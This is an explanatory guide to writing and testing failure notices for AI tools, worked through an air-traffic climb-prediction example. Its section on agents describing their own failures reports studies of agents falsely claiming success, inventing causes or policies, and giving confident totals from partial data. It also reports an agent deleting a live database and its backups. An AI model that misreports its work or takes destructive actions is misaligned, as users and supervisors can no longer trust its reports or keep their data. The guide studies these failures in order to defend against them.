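|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Afterwards | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Possibly, afterwards | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must alert crews through at least two senses, usually sight and hearing. Green is unsuitable for an advisory because it normally means that all is well. The rule also limits the use of red and amber for other purposes, so that crews don't get used to seeing them.

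CS 25.1322 covers flight decks and not controllers' screens, but EASA's HF-31 refers to it, and the principle works for both. The level depends on how soon the user has to notice and act, which may have little to do with how badly the equipment is broken. The climb tool's failures might be classified like this:

| Failure | Level for the controller | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions too high, and an approved climb now leads too close to another aircraft | Warning | The controller must stop the climb now |
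| Predictions too high, no aircraft converging | Caution | The controller must know before approving the next climb |
| No predictions on any screen | Caution | The controller must switch to another method |
| Predictions taking 20 seconds | Advisory | The controller may want to use another method |
| Monitor not running | Advisory | The predictions are probably fine, but nothing is checking them |
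| Weather feed lost, equally good backup in use | None | The controller has nothing to do |

The first two rows can have the same cause, such as a failed weather feed, but the traffic differs, so the software has to check for converging aircraft before it picks a level. EASA similarly allows an alert to become more urgent in some phases of flight. Its guidance also supports the last row, since losing one of several sensors may not require an alert, but losing the only sensor does.

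Experts can disagree about alert levels. A team whose policy paper EASA published concluded that when an aircraft loses the guidance for its landing approach, pilots must know immediately but don't always have to act immediately, so the loss would be a caution in some cases. In another paper, the FAA reports "significant differences in interpretation" between authorities over the alerting rule, including how it applies to the flags that mark a failed reading on a pilot's main display. Designers of AI tools have less experience to draw on, so they should at least record why they chose each level.

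A notice about the climb tool also competes with other alerts for the controller's attention. After investigating the collision of an airliner and an Army helicopter over the Potomac River, the NTSB (2026) recommended making controllers' conflict alerts more noticeable and matching them to the severity of the conflict. If the climb tool turned red for every fault, conflict alerts would be harder to notice. The tool should use red only when the controller must act on an aircraft immediately.

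### What to put first

For most notices, a sensible order is the effect on the result, what to do, which results are affected, and the cause:

> Predicted climb rates for all aircraft are up to 500 feet per minute too high. Use measured rates (F4) and recheck climbs approved since 14:05. The weather feed has stopped.

The lines are in this order mainly because somebody may interrupt the controller after any of them. Unlike "Weather feed stopped", the first line is useful by itself.

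If users have no time to read, the action comes first and the rest can wait, as with the spoken cockpit warning "Pull up". If the fault affects only one aircraft, the notice belongs beside that aircraft's number, so that its position shows which aircraft is affected.

The strongest precedent for putting the cause first comes from the cockpit. EASA recommends text messages that start with the system (such as HYD for hydraulics), then give the location and the condition (such as FAIL or LOW). This works because the message directs a trained crew to a checklist of actions. A tool that used this format without a checklist would name the failure without telling users what to do about it.

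EASA also wants users of AI systems to learn what went wrong and why, and HF-31 does not specify the order of this information. Stating the cause briefly on the last line, with more detail behind a button, would meet this aim without delaying the controller. Microsoft similarly advises makers of AI products to let users access an explanation of why the system behaved as it did.

The cause should appear higher in the notice when it changes what the user does. For example, a programmer who learns that a login has expired can log in again. A controller who learns that the weather feed has stopped can avoid any fallback that uses the same feed, but could still safely use climb rates measured by radar.

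There is little direct evidence on the best order. In *Supporting Industrial Test-Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Systems* (2026), people who investigate failed product tests read reports written by an AI system, and they did not always want the cause first, even though their job is to find it. They repeatedly named the evidence section as one of the most valuable parts, because it pointed them to the relevant logs before they accepted or rejected the proposed cause. They thought starting with the cause could be useful in meetings.

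*MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) tested error messages on AI agents instead of people. Agents that received only the cause of a missing permission or a reached usage limit gave up without a repair in at least 89% of trials. For the missing permission, naming the login tool raised the recovery rate to 53%, compared with 28% for "Please re-authorize to continue." But removing an unsuitable terminal command from one message raised recovery by 37.5 percentage points. People may respond differently, but it seems wise to name the exact key to press and to leave out any instruction that might be wrong.

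An explanation can also make people trust a system too much, as the 2003 soldier-spotting experiments showed. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explanations changed neither people's confidence in their decisions nor their reported reliance.

### Three notices rewritten

| Effect | Poor notice | Better notice |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate | WARNING: Temperature input fault 3E. Model performance degraded. Results may be inaccurate. | Predicted climb rates up to 500 feet per minute too high. Use measured rates (F4). Recheck climbs approved since 14:05. All aircraft. Weather feed stopped. |
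| Late | Server busy. Please wait. | Climb predictions taking about 20 seconds. If you need a rate sooner, use the measured one (F4). All aircraft. Server overloaded. |
| Unavailable | Oops! Something went wrong. We apologise for any inconvenience. | No climb predictions on this screen. Use measured rates (F4). Conflict alerts working. Connection lost at 14:05. |

The first poor notice puts the effect last and leaves out its size and direction. "Degraded" adds nothing to "may be inaccurate", and the fault code is useful only to an engineer, who can find it in the log. The word "WARNING" is also wrong unless the controller has to act immediately. The new version is a caution, so it should appear in amber with a sound.

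"Please wait" is a bad instruction for a controller who may have two aircraft converging. The new version gives the length of the wait and another way to get the number, so the controller can choose whether to wait. It includes no assurance that late predictions are as good as usual, because some may be out of date.

The third poor notice could describe almost any failure of any product. Its apology would be fine on a web page, but here it takes up the space where the fallback should be. The replacement shows the controller what is missing and what still works. It covers only "this screen" because a workstation that has lost its connection can't detect whether the others are working, though the supervisor can find out. Similarly, "Conflict alerts working" should appear only if the workstation has just checked that they are.

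### Numbers, words and ranges

Some faults leave results partly reliable, and the notice has to express how reliable they still are. Words such as "likely" are quick to read, but people disagree about what they mean.

In *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) reanalysed an experiment in which 924 adults read statements from US intelligence reports. The reports use an official scale on which "likely" means 55–80% and "unlikely" means 20–45%. Participants gave the range of probabilities they thought each word meant, and the researchers calculated how much of that range fell inside the official one.

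| What readers saw | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| The word alone | 51% |
| The word, with a link to the official scale | 60% |
| The word, with its range on pointing at it | 60% |
| The word with its range beside it, as in "likely [55–80%]" | 82% |

A notice should print the range beside the word, because a key on another page helps much less. "Unlikely" produced the least agreement of the four terms tested.

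Even a reader who knows the scale may find a word too imprecise to act on. The programmer in the earlier example should use code unchecked if more than 90% of it is right. "Very likely" officially means 80–95%, so the programmer can't tell from "this code is very likely correct" whether to check it.

A notice's wording can also influence how people respond. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* (Teigen, 2022) explains that "it is possible" draws attention to an event happening, while "it is doubtful" draws attention to it not happening. "Predictions may still be right" and "predictions may be wrong" could describe the same fault, but the first seems more likely to keep a controller using the tool.

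A percentage looks more exact, but users may not know what it is a percentage of. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about confidence indicators. Some took a percentage to be the chance that the answer was correct. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already double-checked, which would be a reason to check less.

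Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 US adults one chatbot answer each. Some answers came with a label, a percentage (85% or 30%) or a sentence indicating high or low confidence. Across these formats, people rated high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and low-confidence answers at 3.62. A drop from 85% to 30% should have lowered ratings by more than that. However, participants rated a screenshot and had nothing to lose, so their ratings may not predict what they would do with an answer they needed.

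Once participants learned whether the answer was right, their trust depended largely on that, and confident wrong answers reduced it the most. A provider that keeps displaying "85%" during a fault can therefore expect to lose more trust than one that displays a lower figure.

A range in the user's units avoids most of these problems. A controller planning a gap can allow for "up to 500 feet per minute too high" but not for "70% reliable." *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards* (2025) recommends translating confidence values into familiar concepts or suggested actions, and displaying numbers where people expect them. For a programmer, the notice could compare the current error rate with the usual one: "About 12 in 100 answers are wrong today, instead of 2."

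A vague notice may cause more distrust than an honest range, though designers sometimes fear that a range will make people distrust everything. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, a bare acknowledgement of uncertainty made information seem less trustworthy than a numerical range did. Both forms convey uncertainty, since participants in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* saw figures as more uncertain whether the uncertainty was given in words or numbers. A failure notice is supposed to reduce trust, but "some uncertainty" gives readers no way to judge how much less to trust the results.

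All of this assumes that somebody has measured the number, and asking a language model to rate its own confidence is a poor substitute for measuring it. The model in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of uncertain cases when it answered in words, and in 80% when it answered with a number. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) found that language models take probability words to mean higher chances than people do, so a model that passes on somebody else's notice could distort it.

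### One fault, many alerts

A clear notice can still fail if it arrives with five others. The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (September 2019) describes how this happened on the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

On both flights, a sensor on the left side gave a false reading of the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Flight-control software called MCAS, which is not AI, responded by repeatedly pushing the nose down. The false reading also made the captain's control column shake, which warns of a stall, and set off alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides disagreed. None of the alerts in the NTSB's account identified the faulty sensor.

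Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The simulator moved the stabiliser (the adjustable surface on the tail) as MCAS would but did not simulate the sensor fault, so the test pilots faced the nose-down movement without the shaking column and the disagreement alerts. Boeing assumed that crews would recognise a runaway stabiliser and follow the procedure for one.

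Real crews faced multiple alerts at once. The fault also occurred on the flight before the first crash, on the same aircraft with different pilots, who noticed the automatic movement, switched it off, worked through three separate checklists and landed. The crews on the two accident flights responded differently. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how multiple alerts could affect pilots' responses, and called for systems that direct pilots to the most important action. It compared the crashes to the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009, when a series of messages did not help the crew work out that the aircraft's speed probes were blocked.

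Better alerts might not have been enough. Flight data suggest that the second crew used the right switches, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down and they had to keep pulling back on the controls. The NTSB was also working from preliminary information, but its criticism of the tests still holds because Boeing tested the effect of the fault without the alerts that came with it.

The climb tool could have a similar problem. When the weather feed stops, separate checks may report that the data is old, that predictions disagree with the performance table, and that recent predictions were too high. EASA describes a "collector message", which replaces several alerts when the combined fault needs a different response from the individual faults. For the climb tool, this message could be a single notice that predicted rates are too high.

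If the software combines alerts that it wrongly assumes have a common source, the collector message could hide a second, unrelated fault. The individual alerts should therefore stay available, with a count. On one cockpit display described in Garmin's *System Alert Messages*, the seventh line becomes a count when there are more than seven messages, and the crew can open the full list. That display groups messages by level and puts the newest first, which helps the crew spot changes. In a chain of failures, however, this order can push the first alert, often the one closest to the source, down the list.

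If the software can't identify the source of the failure, it can still display "Climb predictions unreliable. Use measured rates (F4)." The effect and the action don't depend on a diagnosis, which is another reason to put them first. EASA warns that users may not have the training to recognise cascading AI failures, let alone fix them.

### Who gets which version

The same failure calls for different notices to different people.

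| Reader | Notice |
|---|---|
| Controller | Predicted climb rates up to 500 feet per minute too high. Use measured rates (F4). |
| Supervisor | Climb predictions wrong on all screens since 14:05. Repair not before 15:00. Consider limiting traffic into busy sectors. Weather feed stopped. |
| Engineer | Weather feed stopped at 14:05. Software reusing last temperature. Backup feed not responding. |
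| Passenger | Your flight will leave about 20 minutes late because controllers are leaving more room between aircraft. |

The supervisor also needs to know the expected duration, to plan staffing and traffic, and the cause, to know whom to call about the feed. Passengers can't use a climb rate, so their notice covers only the delay. They would need more information if the failure had affected a result about them. For example, a patient whose flow test came out too high needs to know which test was wrong and how to get the corrected result, in words that don't assume medical training.

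The software should fill in all versions of the notice from one record. Otherwise the supervisor's notice may list the fault as starting at 14:05 and the engineer's at 14:20, and people will waste time working out whether there are two faults.

Some people need to hear soon after the event. The NTSB asked the FAA to notify those involved in near-collisions while the relevant data still exist. An airline whose aircraft came too close to another because of a bad prediction also needs prompt notice, since its own recordings may help explain what happened.

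### Users who cannot see the screen

Many failure notices unintentionally depend on sight, such as a spinning icon that stops, an answer that breaks off partway, or a number that turns grey. In *More Than Just Access*, Dey, Saifuzzaman and Akter (2026) interviewed 19 blind and low-vision people in the United States who use AI tools with screen readers, software that reads the display aloud. They point out that sighted users can easily infer from such cues that a response has stalled, failed or come out incomplete, while blind users often cannot.

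Blind users may also have no way to check the result. One participant caught a wrong measurement only because they already knew the subject; the tool had not indicated a possible error. Others could not use some tools properly because buttons and text fields were unlabelled. Even a clear notice won't help blind users if their screen reader can't detect it.

Dey and colleagues recommend that tools announce, without relying on vision, when a process is still running, when it has failed and when the system has low confidence in its answer. They did not test such announcements, but the advice is easy to follow. The software can put "No prediction" in an empty field, because a screen reader may silently skip a blank one. It can also place the notice before the result in the reading order, so that the user doesn't hear a wrong number before the caveat.

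Much of this also helps people who can see. Colour-blind users can't rely on colour alone, and some cockpit displays have only one colour. EASA requires these displays to distinguish alert levels in other ways, such as shape, size or position. Spoken alerts reach a pilot who is looking out of the window. The NTSB wants spoken traffic alerts to include the other aircraft's direction, distance and relative altitude, and whether it is climbing or descending.

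Spoken messages are confusing when they overlap, so an urgent alert has to interrupt a less urgent one, which can be repeated afterwards if it still applies. Listeners also miss words, so EASA advises against starting a spoken message with "don't". Somebody who misses the first word of "Don't use predicted climb rates" will hear an instruction to use them. "Ignore predicted climb rates" is safer because it is no longer an instruction without its first word.

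## When the AI system describes its own failure

Designers write most failure notices in advance, and software fills in the times and numbers. A language model can also write its own notices. This matters most for agents, which are language models that carry out a task in several steps using tools such as databases and email. An agent that finishes with "I couldn't reach the weather records, so this list may be incomplete" seems to satisfy EASA's HF-31, because it diagnoses a failure and tells the user how it affects the result.

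Suppose the climb tool's weather feed has failed. A supervisor asks an agent to find the climbs that controllers approved using bad predictions, and to message the five controllers on duty. The agent's report can go wrong in several ways:

- **It doesn't notice a failure.** The database connection drops, the query returns nothing, and the agent reports, "Done. No climbs need rechecking."
- **It gets the cause wrong.** The agent notices the empty result but blames the supervisor's access rights, so the supervisor spends ten minutes asking for permission they already have.
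- **It reports something untrue.** Two of the five messages bounce, and the agent writes, "All five controllers notified."

An honest agent can still miss a failure, and one that diagnoses the failure correctly can still leave it out of its report.

### Noticing that something failed

Agents are much better at noticing failures that come with an error message. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) injected faults while six models worked on tasks such as booking travel and managing files. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when a tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They also saw a problem in 26.8% of trials with no injected fault, partly because the test systems produced some real errors. A wrong value therefore raised the rate by only 32 percentage points. Telling the agents to check each result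 did not help.

Incomplete data is especially easy to miss. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) describes an agent that had to add up a company's revenue. Its tool returned only half the rows, but the agent reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The right answer was $48,750. Across 2,100 runs with injected faults, four models gave a confident wrong answer 17.3% of the time. The rate was 38.3% when the tool returned partial data and 15.3% when it refused access.

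None of those four models is among today's leaders, but stronger models have a similar weakness. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi, 2026) tested three versions of GPT-5.6 on a database that silently mishandled requests, for example by ignoring one of the search conditions. The agents gave a wrong count 70.2% of the time. The test was hard because the database returned only a plausible number and the agents could not look at the records behind it. It was also realistic, since 11 of the 15 public research databases that Dip and colleagues examined had at least one silent fault of this kind.

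Users often miss such failures too, so a mistake can get past both the agent and the person it works for. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, classified 695 publicly reported incidents involving chatbots and agents. In 152 of them, nobody noticed an error before it affected later actions or other people. (Incident databases contain what journalists and users chose to report, so this doesn't show how common the problem is.)

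### Identifying the cause

An agent that gets an empty result often cannot determine why it is empty, and only software closer to the fault can.

There is less evidence about how often agents get causes wrong. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with tools that never returned a usable value. One kind of bad response was a refusal with an invented reason. For example, a model might say that it cannot access account balances when it has a tool for that purpose and the tool has returned a corrupted value. A customer who believed this would give up instead of trying again later.

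Invented reasons made up at most 1.74% of responses in the main analysis. However, Sethi and colleagues counted a response as honest if it blamed the failed tool, so the model did not have to work out why the tool had failed. The low figure therefore does not show that the model could find the right cause.

An invented cause can do damage when it comes through an official channel. Wang and colleagues describe how customers of the coding tool Cursor asked about a login bug. An AI support agent called "Sam" replied that the login problem was expected behaviour under a policy of one device per user. No such policy existed, but customers took the reply as an official statement, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Sam was explaining a fault in another part of the product, but an agent could just as easily invent a policy to explain its own fault.

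### Reporting it truthfully

Some agents claim to have finished work they haven't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what customer-service agents told simulated customers with what the database recorded. One airline agent announced a $686 refund that did not exist. Agents failed in 1,730 of 9,876 conversations and claimed success in 616 of those failures. If they also claimed success every time they succeeded, about 7% of their claims of success were false.

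The rate of false success claims depended heavily on the model and the setting. GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures and Qwen3-Max-Thinking in 79%. Agents falsely claimed success in nearly half of failed airline and retail tasks, but in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check whether the repair had worked. This check may explain the difference, although Advani studied only one such setting.

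Agents also overstate their work when there is no customer to reassure. In a second test, Advani looked at agents that used apps for email, shopping and payments, and were supposed to record each task as a success or a failure. Of 1,879 failed tasks with a recorded status, the agents marked 1,425 (76%) as successes. The agents used older models, such as GPT-4o.

These tests don't show whether the agents knew that their reports were false. Dip and colleagues came closer to separating noticing a failure from reporting it by warning seven other models that a result had failed a check. The models' stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43, and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning. Even so, 70.1% of answers were wrong, compared with 74.0% with no check. When the instructions also allowed the answer "cannot be determined", the share of wrong answers fell to 18.2%, though it ranged from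 0% to 59% between models. Many of the models had apparently answered as if a number were required.

### Guessing and declining

A model that declines to answer is giving the user a small failure notice. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tests how often models do this on factual questions. It calls its measure the hallucination rate, which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as

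$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{\text{wrong answers}}{\text{wrong answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions declined}}$$

Leading models seem to differ widely, and the rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra at its maximum effort setting, down from 92% for its predecessor. On the current version of the test, the lowest rate is 4%, for both Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort. (The firm changed the questions in October, so the September figures aren't directly comparable with these.)

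A model with a high rate can still get most of its answers right. For example, if a strong model knows the answers to 80 out of 100 questions and guesses on 51% of the rest, it gives about 10 wrong answers and declines about 10 times. A weaker model that knows 60 answers and guesses on 4% of the rest gives one or two wrong answers and declines 38 times. The weaker model answers fewer questions, but 97% of its answers are right, compared with 89% for the stronger one.

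Agents can also rate their confidence in finished work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to do this after each task. Newer models' ratings were closer to their success rates, but on one of the two sets of tasks, newer models were no better than older ones at rating their successes above their failures. If an agent succeeds at 80 tasks out of 100 and reports "80% confident" every time, its ratings match its success rate, but the user can't tell which 20 tasks to redo.

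### Taking the status from logs

Designers don't have to rely on the model to report whether a task succeeded. The software that runs the agent's tool calls can record whether a query finished, how many records it returned and whether each message arrived. The supervisor's screen could show that record beside the agent's own words:

| Software's record | Agent's account |
|---|---|
| Database query failed at 14:31. No records read. | No climbs need rechecking. |
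| 3 of 5 messages delivered. Sectors 4 and 7 not reached. | All five controllers notified. |

The supervisor can see at once that the search needs repeating and that two controllers need a phone call.

A log can also be misleading if it records only that a call succeeded. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) gives the example of a database that returns the first 1,000 of 10,000 records, which an agent then presents as "the records". The log should therefore include "1,000 of 10,000 records read", and the software should treat the shortfall as an error.

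Turning silent failures into explicit errors also makes the agent's reports more reliable. In Sethi and colleagues' test, the model with typical instructions never gave a dishonest report when the tool's status was "error", but 45.3% of its reports were dishonest when the status was "ok" and the tool had blanked out the value.

Some silent failures take extra queries to find. Suppose the agent queries a database for the number of climbs above 29,000 feet that controllers have approved since 14:05. The software can also query the number at or below 29,000 feet and the total, and the first two counts should add up to the total. If the database ignores the height condition, it might return 40 for all three queries, so the first two counts would add up to 80 instead of 40.

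Dip and colleagues built checks like this one. When a result failed twice, their software withheld the number instead of leaving the agent to decide. Wrong answers fell from 74.0% to 1.7% for the seven models and from 70.2% to 0.5% for the GPT-5.6 models. The seven models' accuracy on fault-free tasks did not change. However, the software mostly replaced wrong answers with "cannot be determined" and rarely helped the agent find the right one. It also misses any fault that leaves the sums correct.

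Warnings to the agent may work better when the agent has another way to do the job. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) cites a test in which the software attached a note to each suspect result, naming the problem and other tools to try. Task success rose from 10.9% to 28.1%.

### Checking a claim before the user sees it

When an agent claims to have done something, the software can check for the result before displaying the claim. If the agent writes "Your refund has been processed" but the payment system has no record of a refund, the customer should see "Refund not confirmed" instead.

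Asking another language model to judge the claim is a poor substitute. Advani tested five models as judges and found that they tended to accept confident closing messages. If staff reviewed the 10% of conversations that the best judge rated most suspicious, they would catch 13% of the false claims. With a much simpler program that counts words and phrases, they would catch 72%, though half of the conversations it flagged would be false alarms.

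Checks in ordinary code have limits too. Kaynar and colleagues combined a supervising model with code that compared the agent's answer with what its tools had returned. The rate of confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% to 10.8%, but with partial data it was still 32.1%, down from 38.3%. A total of $32,000 matches the half of the rows that the tool returned, so the code can catch the error only if it has a record that the other half is missing.

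An easier measure is to have the model report a failure. When Sethi and colleagues told the model to begin each reply with a line giving the retrieval status as OK or FAILED, dishonest reports fell from 14.1% to 0.87%. Software can read this line and display a standard notice. But every tool call in the test failed, so the experiment didn't measure how often the model would report a failure when the tool was working. Some replies gave a false explanation after a correct FAILED line.

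### What the model can add

A model can describe a failure in plain words even if nobody foresaw it and wrote a fixed message for it. Suppose an agent is loading aircraft weights into the climb tool and writes, "This airline's aircraft seem to weigh less than half as much as last week. The file may be in kilograms, so I haven't loaded it." The log would show only that the file opened normally, but the agent's message gives an engineer the likely cause and what to check. The engineer can also ask the agent follow-up questions.

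Agents do catch some failures of this kind. Kaynar and colleagues found that confident wrong answers rose from 17.3% to 25.6% when the models could not write out their reasoning before acting, which suggests that the reasoning sometimes exposed bad data. Wang and colleagues describe an agent that removed a stranger from a waiting list while testing what a booking system could do. When someone asked it to undo this, the agent reported that it could not restore the person's place, a problem that few designers would have prepared a message for.

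An AI system can admit a failure frankly without telling users what they need to know. A Cursor coding agent deleted a company's live database and its backups, then wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Its users needed to know which data was gone and whether any copy survived. An agent's account of a failure should meet the same standard as any other notice, and software should supply the facts it can check.

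When the agent's account disagrees with the log, the software can let the account lower the status but never raise it. If the log shows a complete search but the agent reports a possible problem with the data, the supervisor should see that report, labelled as unconfirmed. The status should stay "failed" when the log shows a failed search, even if the agent reports that it has finished.

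## Testing whether the notice leads to the right reliance

To find out whether a failure notice works, designers have to watch what people do with the system's results when some are right and some are wrong. An air traffic controller can understand the notice, and even like it, but still approve the same climb they would have approved without it. Another may become so wary that they ignore good predictions along with bad ones.

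### Setting up the test

The climb tool's test could use a simulator with recorded traffic. The participants should be working controllers, because the engineers who built the tool already know how it fails. The controllers should have a normal workload, with pilots calling and other alerts sounding, and the tool should work correctly for most of the session.

The software then introduces all three kinds of failure without warning: the temperature reading freezes and predictions become up to 500 feet per minute too high, predictions arrive 20 seconds late, or predictions disappear. Participants should know that equipment may fail, as they would on a real shift, but not what will fail or when. The session should also include some false alarms, because a real monitor produces them and they affect how people respond to the next notice.

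Designers should assign controllers at random to the new notice or to the old one (or to none, if the tool never had one). If 80% of controllers with the new notice stop a dangerous climb in time, but 78% of the comparison group also stop it because they can see the aircraft on radar, the notice has achieved very little.

Only the first failure is a real surprise. Afterwards, participants will probably watch the tool more closely than they would at work. Study designers should therefore vary which failure comes first, and analyse the first failures separately.

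### What to measure

| Measure | How to record it | A good result for the climb tool |
|---|---|---|
| Time to notice | Seconds from the notice appearing to the first response | Early enough to stop the climb within 90 seconds |
| Correct statement of the effect | Pause the simulation and ask what is wrong | "Predictions are too high, by up to 500 feet per minute" |
| Correct next action | Compare with actions that experts chose before the test | Uses measured rates and rechecks climbs approved since the fault began |
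| Reliance | Compare answers before and after seeing the prediction | Rejects wrong predictions and still uses right ones |

Average response times can hide a serious problem. If nine controllers respond in 10 seconds and one takes three minutes, the average is 27 seconds, but the slowest controller has missed the deadline. The share of people who respond in time is more informative.

People can do well on one measure and badly on the next, and each kind of mistake needs a different fix. If controllers are slow to notice, the display may need a sound or a better position. If they answer "the weather feed has stopped", they understand the cause but not the effect, so the wording needs revising. If they state the effect correctly but then do the wrong thing, the instruction may be missing or impractical.

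### The two reliance ratios

Counting how often people accept right results and reject wrong ones can mismeasure appropriate reliance, because a person can agree with a result without relying on it. If a controller already expects an aircraft to pass safely and the tool predicts the same, the controller's final answer doesn't show whether they relied on the tool.

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, solve this by asking people for an answer first, then showing them the AI's answer and letting them change their mind. They count only the cases in which one of the two was right and the other wrong:

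$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user switched to the AI's right answer}}{\text{times the user was wrong at first and the AI was right}}$$

$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{times the user kept their own right answer}}{\text{times the user was right at first and the AI was wrong}}$$

A low score on the first ratio indicates underreliance, and a low score on the second indicates overreliance. A perfect user would score 100% on both, but Schemmer and colleagues don't expect this in practice, because some AI errors follow no pattern that a person could recognise.

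The ratios need questions with a right answer, such as "Will this aircraft be at least 1,000 feet above the other when their paths cross?" When the answer is a number, researchers can use the "weight of advice", one of the measures that *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* reviews. It is how far a person moves from their own estimate toward the AI's, as a fraction of the gap between the two. A controller who first estimates 1,400 feet per minute, sees a prediction of 2,000 and settles on 1,700 has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. A good notice should lower the weight people give to wrong predictions much more than the weight they give to right ones.

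Schemmer and colleagues tested their ratios with 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Some participants also saw which words had most influenced the AI. These explanations raised relative AI reliance from 29.6% to 38.9%, a difference that was only just statistically significant. Relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations therefore seem to have reduced underreliance without changing overreliance much.

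Asking for a first answer changes the task, as Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge. A controller at work sees the prediction straight away, whereas someone who has worked through the problem first may stick to their own answer. It makes sense to record the other measures in a natural session first, then collect the ratios in a separate one.

The ratios also don't apply when the tool gives no answer. For late results, designers can measure how long people wait before using the fallback, and whether they act on an outdated forecast. For an outage, they can check whether people carry out the fallback correctly.

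### A notice that only makes people cautious

Suppose designers collect 80 cases from controllers without a notice and 80 from controllers with one. In 40 cases from each group, the controller's first answer is right and the tool's is wrong, and in the other 40 the reverse is true. The last column shows what a good notice might achieve.

| Result | No notice | Tested notice | Good notice |
|---|---|---|---|
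| Kept their own right answer, of 40 | 22 (55%) | 32 (80%) | 32 (80%) |
| Switched to the tool's right answer, of 40 | 34 (85%) | 24 (60%) | 34 (85%) |
| Right final answers, of 80 | 56 | 56 | 66 |

The tested notice prevented ten errors and caused ten, because it made controllers less willing to accept the tool's answers, whether right or wrong. They accepted its answer 52 times without the notice and 32 times with it. A designer who measured only overreliance would have judged the notice a success, since controllers accepted 18 wrong answers without it and 8 with it.

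A simple check is to subtract the share of wrong answers that people accept from the share of right answers they accept. Without a notice, the difference is 85% minus 45%, or 40 percentage points. With the tested notice, it is 60% minus 20%, also 40 points, so the notice did not help controllers tell right answers from wrong ones. With the good notice, the difference rises to 65 points.

The wording could explain such a difference, because controllers cannot tell which predictions to reject if the notice leaves out the direction of the error.

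A notice that only makes people cautious can still be useful if it appears at the right time. Suppose that during a real fault, only the controller is right in 60 cases and only the tool is right in 20. If the tested notice changed behaviour by the same 25 percentage points, it would prevent 15 errors and cause 5. During a false alarm, the numbers might be reversed, and the notice would prevent 5 errors and cause 15. Designers therefore need to combine the ratios with the monitor's false alarm rate and the harm each kind of error does.

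They also need many cases. Even if all the cases were independent, the rise from 22 to 32 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 45 percentage points. Several answers from one controller are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. Most cases also don't count toward a given ratio. If controllers are right 70% of the time and the tool is right 50% of the time, independently of each other, the controller is wrong and the tool is right in only 15% of cases, so collecting 40 of those would take about 267 cases in total.

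Real experiments have found similar trade-offs. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people were more likely to switch to correct advice when explanations included examples than when they didn't. But people who saw examples were less likely to keep their own correct answers than people who saw no explanation. The examples seem to have made people more willing to accept both right and wrong advice, which is the reverse of the tested notice's effect.

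A higher overall score doesn't necessarily mean that people are better at rejecting wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

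### Why trust questionnaires are a poor substitute

Asking people whether they trust a system takes much less work than running a simulation, but their answers may not reflect a change in behaviour. In the hotel review experiment, average trust was 4.45 out of 7 without explanations and 4.40 with them, even though people who saw explanations switched to correct advice more often.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* compared people's answers about trust and intended reliance with how often they agreed with the AI's advice. The correlation was 0.425, so the answers accounted for only about 18% of the variation in agreement.

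Even a trust questionnaire that predicted behaviour well would not show what designers most need to know, which is whether people accept the AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones. Schemmer and colleagues found that people with more trust in the AI switched to right advice more often but kept their own right answers less often. If trust falls after a notice, people may therefore be rejecting more wrong answers, more right ones, or both. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* adds that people can express high trust in a system simply because it agrees with them.

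### Rare failures and calibration debt

Rare failures are hard to study because almost all of a realistic test would be normal operation. If the climb tool fails in 1% of shifts, researchers would have to observe about 4,000 shifts to see 40 failures. They can make the tool fail more often, but participants would then learn to expect failures.

Researchers can instead give each participant one surprise. Suppose half of controllers respond correctly with the old notice and 80% with the new one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement, researchers need nearly 40 controllers in each group. Testing each of the three kinds of failure as a surprise would take more than 230 controllers in all, and few organisations can spare that many. A reasonable compromise is to use the most dangerous failure as the surprise and accept less certain results for the others.

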